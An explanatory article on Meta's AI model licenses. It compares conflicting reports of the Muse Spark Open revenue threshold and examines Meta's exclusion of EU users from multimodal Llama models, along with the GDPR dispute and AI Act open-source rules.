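The new license sets its threshold by revenue instead of users, but published accounts conflict. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that a company needs a separate agreement if it sells the model as a hosted service and has had more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, gives the threshold as $20 million a month across the company's whole business and says it applies to deploying the model in general, not only to selling it as a hosted service.

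A small hosting company that earns $30 million a year and sells access to Muse Spark Open would need Meta's agreement on Riley's account, but would be far below the limit on Lambert's. A retailer that earns $50 million a month and puts the model in its shopping app would need agreement on Lambert's account but not on Riley's. Lambert says other publishers use such thresholds to get a share of the revenue from companies that resell access to their models. That purpose fits a rule aimed at hosting companies, as Riley describes, but it doesn't settle whether the limit is monthly or yearly. Only the license text can settle that, and a company near either limit would need to check it.

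| | Llama 4 | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Llama 4 Community License | Apache 2.0 | Muse Model License |
| Who needs a separate agreement | Companies with over 700 million monthly users before release | Nobody | Some companies with over $20 million in revenue; accounts differ on the period and on who is covered |
| Military and critical infrastructure use | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
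| Label on products | "Built with Llama" | None | "Built with Muse Spark Open" (Riley) or "Built with Muse" (Lambert) |
| Training other models on its output | Allowed, if the new model's name begins with "Llama" | Allowed | License terms also apply to output (Lambert) |

On either account, Muse Spark Open has the same two problems as Llama. Its license treats some companies differently because of their revenue, and it forbids certain fields of use. The revenue threshold could also affect many more companies than Llama's user threshold did, since far more companies earn $20 million, even in a month, than have 700 million users.

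It's less clear whether Meta gates the download. Meta offers the weights on Hugging Face and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its announcement doesn't mention an application or a review, though users may still have to accept terms on the download page. A gate on Meta's own page would have limited effect because others already distribute the model. Unsloth offers a converted copy, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, under the same license, with download instructions and no visible access form.

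Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, considers Muse Spark Open by far the strongest American open-weight model but thinks its license is what is most likely to hold it back. His complaint is more commercial than the OSI's. Because the terms extend to the model's output, developers can't be sure it is safe to train other models on that output. Lambert grants that the license permits internal research and applications, and that licenses haven't so far decided which models people adopt. But Meta is trying to win back developers who can choose among many strong Chinese models, and Lambert thinks a complicated custom license is an unnecessary risk.

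Lambert also expects that many users will ignore the terms, as almost everyone did with the "Built with" labels, and that Meta will pursue only the worst violations. If he is right, the license will mostly deter companies that have their lawyers review it.

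## Why were EU users excluded from Llama's multimodal models?

When Meta released Llama 3.2 on September 25, 2024, it refused to license two of the four models to people and companies based in the European Union. These two were the first Llama models that could take images as well as text. Meta blamed uncertainty over European privacy law, but that explanation only partly fits the terms of the exclusion.

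### The clause and the download block

The two multimodal models had 11 and 90 billion parameters, according to Slator's *Llama 3.2 Launch*. Meta's *USE POLICY* for Llama 3.2 withholds the rights to them from individuals domiciled in the EU and from companies whose principal place of business is there. The policy exempts end users of a product or service that contains one of the models.

Someone who read only the license could easily miss the exclusion of EU users. Meta grants "worldwide" rights in the license and mentions the exclusion only in the acceptable use policy, after the list of forbidden uses. This is an odd place for it, because the exclusion determines who gets a license, while the rest of the policy covers what licensees may not do.

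Meta also had the downloads blocked on Hugging Face, so EU users could not apply for access as people can through the ordinary gate. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* quotes the notice on the model pages that Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU".

The block applies to downloads from the EU, while the clause applies to people who live there and companies based there, so the two don't cover quite the same people. An American tourist in Paris would have a license to use the model but couldn't download it there. A Munich resident could download it while visiting Zurich but would have no license to use it.

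### Who may use the models

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* answers several questions about the exclusion, and together with the clause it settles most ordinary cases:

- A hobbyist in Munich can't run the model at home, but may use an app that contains it.
- A German company can't build on the model. If it has an American subsidiary, the subsidiary may, as long as the German parent takes no part in developing or distributing the result.
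- An engineer who lives in Berlin and works for an American company may use the model for that job, even from the company's Berlin office. The same engineer can't use it for a personal project in the evening.
- An American company may sell a product containing the model in the EU, and its European customers may use it.

The exclusion therefore does little to keep the models away from European consumers. It mainly affects European developers, who may have to compete at home with American companies that can use a model they can't. When Meta announced its plans in July 2024, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the plans might also stop non-EU companies from offering products in the EU that used the models, but the clause Meta eventually wrote was narrower.

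A harder case is a French startup that builds its app on a copy of the model run by an American hosting company. The startup is the hosting company's customer, but it is also developing its own product, and Meta doesn't clearly say in its answers which of these matters.

### From some of the models to all of them

Text-only models stayed available. EU users could download the two smaller Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, as usual.

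Meta repeated the clause for Llama 3.3 in December 2024, although the 70-billion-parameter model it released takes only text. A user named ptrdvn asked on Hugging Face whether the exclusion applied to this model (*Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*). A member of Meta's Llama team replied that it covered only multimodal models, so the clause had no effect on Llama 3.3.

Meta used the same wording again for Llama 4 in April 2025. The clause had excluded EU developers from half of the Llama 3.2 models, but this time it excluded them from the whole release, because both models, Scout and Maverick, were multimodal. Even a German company that wanted Llama 4 only to summarize documents was excluded, because the clause applies to multimodal models regardless of how they are used. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* (2025) described the release as "groundbreaking and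 open source—but not for the EU".

### The dispute over Europeans' posts

The dispute behind the exclusion began in May 2024, when Meta announced that it would train AI models on European users' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires a legal basis for using personal data. Meta relied on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent, and let people opt out. Meta said it had sent more than 2 billion notifications to users in the EU and briefed regulators months in advance.

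The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 European countries in early June, arguing that Meta needed people to opt in. Meta paused the training later that month. Axios reports that Meta "was ordered" to pause, but Meta called it a request from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises the company because its European headquarters is in Dublin. According to Slator, the Irish commission and other European authorities welcomed the decision. Stefano Fratta, a policy director at Meta, called it a "step backwards" for European innovation.

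On July 17, Meta told Axios that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama model from the EU because regulation there was "unpredictable". A representative complained that European regulators took much longer than others to interpret existing law, and said that Meta needed European data for its products to reflect the region's terminology and culture. Meta also said that Google and OpenAI were already training on European data.

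In a joint article that August, Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, the chief executive of Spotify, said regulators had stopped the training because they couldn't agree on how to apply the law, not because Meta had broken it. On September 19, six days before Llama 3.2 came out, the two executives joined other companies and researchers in an open letter asking for more consistent decisions on the use of European data. The letter said Europe stood to lose two things, open models and multimodal models.

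### Why the AI Act wasn't the main reason

Axios reported that Meta's problem was with the GDPR and not with the EU's AI Act, a separate law that regulates AI systems and the companies that provide them. People often attribute the exclusion to the AI Act, but the dates support Axios's account, since the act's duties for general-purpose models such as Llama didn't start to apply until August 2025.

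Meta's choice of models supports it too. The AI Act is strictest with models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. The largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

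6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the computation at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, yet Meta offered it to EU users in July 2024 because it took only text. Two months later, Meta withheld a multimodal model with 11 billion parameters, whose training computation was far below that threshold. If Meta had been trying to avoid the AI Act, it should have withheld the first model and offered the second.

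### Legal caution or pressure?

Privacy law is a better explanation, but it leaves much unexplained. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* noted that Meta hadn't said exactly what its concerns were. According to *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*, the company wanted to avoid charges, fines or a ban under European privacy law. But if Meta broke the law by training a model on Europeans' data, refusing to license the model to a company in Munich would not undo the violation. And if Meta left the data out, as the pause required for European users' posts, it is unclear why it couldn't release the model in Europe, where it had released the text-only ones.

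Meta didn't exclude Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, which are outside the EU but also apply the GDPR. Britain has a nearly identical law, but Meta told Axios that it didn't see the same uncertainty there and would release the model to British users. So Meta was responding to the regulators at least as much as to the text of the law.

The exclusion can therefore be read as a means of pressure. The Decoder described the July announcement as Meta escalating its conflict with the data protection authorities. European developers lost access to a free model, which gave them a reason to complain to their governments, while Meta could still reach European consumers through other companies' products. Some developers blamed the EU, though Slator also found people asking why only Meta's models were blocked when they could use similar ones from other companies.

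There is no direct evidence that Meta intended this, and ordinary legal caution could have produced much the same clause. Photos raise harder privacy questions than text because they show people's faces, including those of people who never signed up for Facebook. A company unsure how regulators would treat such a model might withhold it to avoid becoming a test case. The Chinese company Tencent had no dispute like Meta's over training on Europeans' Facebook posts, yet its license for HunyuanVideo, a video model released in December 2024, also excludes the EU, along with the United Kingdom. Arunderan, in *Hunyuan License?*, found the exclusion when trying to work out whether Europeans could publish videos made with the model.

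Meta probably acted from both motives. It had a real legal problem, and it also used the threat of withholding models to argue for the rules it wanted.

Later events don't settle the matter. In December 2024, the EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion that developers could sometimes rely on legitimate interests to train AI models. Meta resumed its plans to train on Europeans' public posts the following spring, the Irish commission let it proceed, and training began in late May 2025. Meta kept the exclusion for the models it had already released. If the exclusion had been meant as pressure, Meta would probably have lifted it after getting its way. But Meta had trained those models before the question was settled, so its lawyers may have thought the old risk remained.

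### Does Llama qualify for the AI Act's open source exemption?

Although the AI Act doesn't explain the exclusion, it gives Meta a reason to care whether regulators accept Llama as open source. Article 53 of the act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to do four things:

1. Keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request.
2. Give information about the model to companies that build on it.
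3. Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training data.

Providers of free and open source models are exempt from the first two obligations if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but they must still meet the other two. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, for which "every obligation applies whatever the licence" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*).

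In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission said it would accept a license as open source only if people can access, use, modify and distribute the model without paying and without significant restrictions. Its examples of disqualifying terms include allowing only noncommercial use and adding restrictions based on the number of users. Llama's 700-million-user clause matches the second example almost exactly, so Llama very likely doesn't qualify. Llama 4 is even less likely to qualify because it also excludes EU developers.

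The Commission is more lenient than the Open Source Initiative about which uses a license can forbid. It allows proportionate, nondiscriminatory restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. Meta might be able to defend its ban on weapons development on those grounds, but its ban on operating critical infrastructure looks harder to justify because it covers even safe operation.

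The exclusion also doesn't clearly free Meta from the act. Under the guidelines, a company that unequivocally rules out all distribution and use of its model in the EU can avoid being treated as its provider there. If another company then puts the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company takes on the provider's duties. But Meta expressly allows American companies to sell such products to Europeans, so its exclusion is probably too narrow to qualify.

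The Commission also supplied a template for the training summary and a voluntary code of practice, and *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* covers both. Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the law. Constantin notes that the Commission can fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue.

### Government users

In September 2025, Meta extended its offer of Llama for government and national security work to France, Germany and Italy, among other American allies, and to EU and NATO institutions. The offer was largely consistent with the clause, which excludes individuals and companies and so does not cover a German ministry. A German contractor building a system for the ministry with Llama 4 would still have needed Meta's permission.

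### Can EU users download the Muse models?

Meta did bring the first Muse Spark, a closed model, to the EU. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model lists the company's Irish subsidiary as the provider and April 8, 2026 as the date it entered the EU market.

Developers in the EU, including hobbyists who can't legally run Llama 4, can also use Muse Glimmer, the smaller open-weight model that followed in August. Hugging Face (2026) reports that Glimmer is multimodal, and its Apache license grants the same rights everywhere.

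It is less clear whether EU users are excluded from Muse Spark Open, Meta's much larger model of October 2026. Meta's announcement calls the model "natively multimodal" and doesn't mention an EU exclusion. This is only weak evidence that there isn't one, since Meta put the Llama exclusion in a use policy that many people never read. Nebius, one of the companies hosting the model, is Dutch, but it could have its own agreement with Meta. A European developer would have to check the Muse Model License and any policy attached to it.

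Constantin argues that the AI Act's exemption rewards Meta for releasing Muse Spark Open while keeping its most powerful model, Muse Wonder, closed. But Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify for the exemption, because the revenue threshold in its license is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines.

The model may also be too large for the exemption. It uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each token, so by the same estimate, training it on about 40 trillion tokens would take more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta's announcement doesn't give the amount of training data. If the model is over the threshold and the Commission treats it as a systemic risk, Meta would have to meet the full set of duties even under an Apache license.
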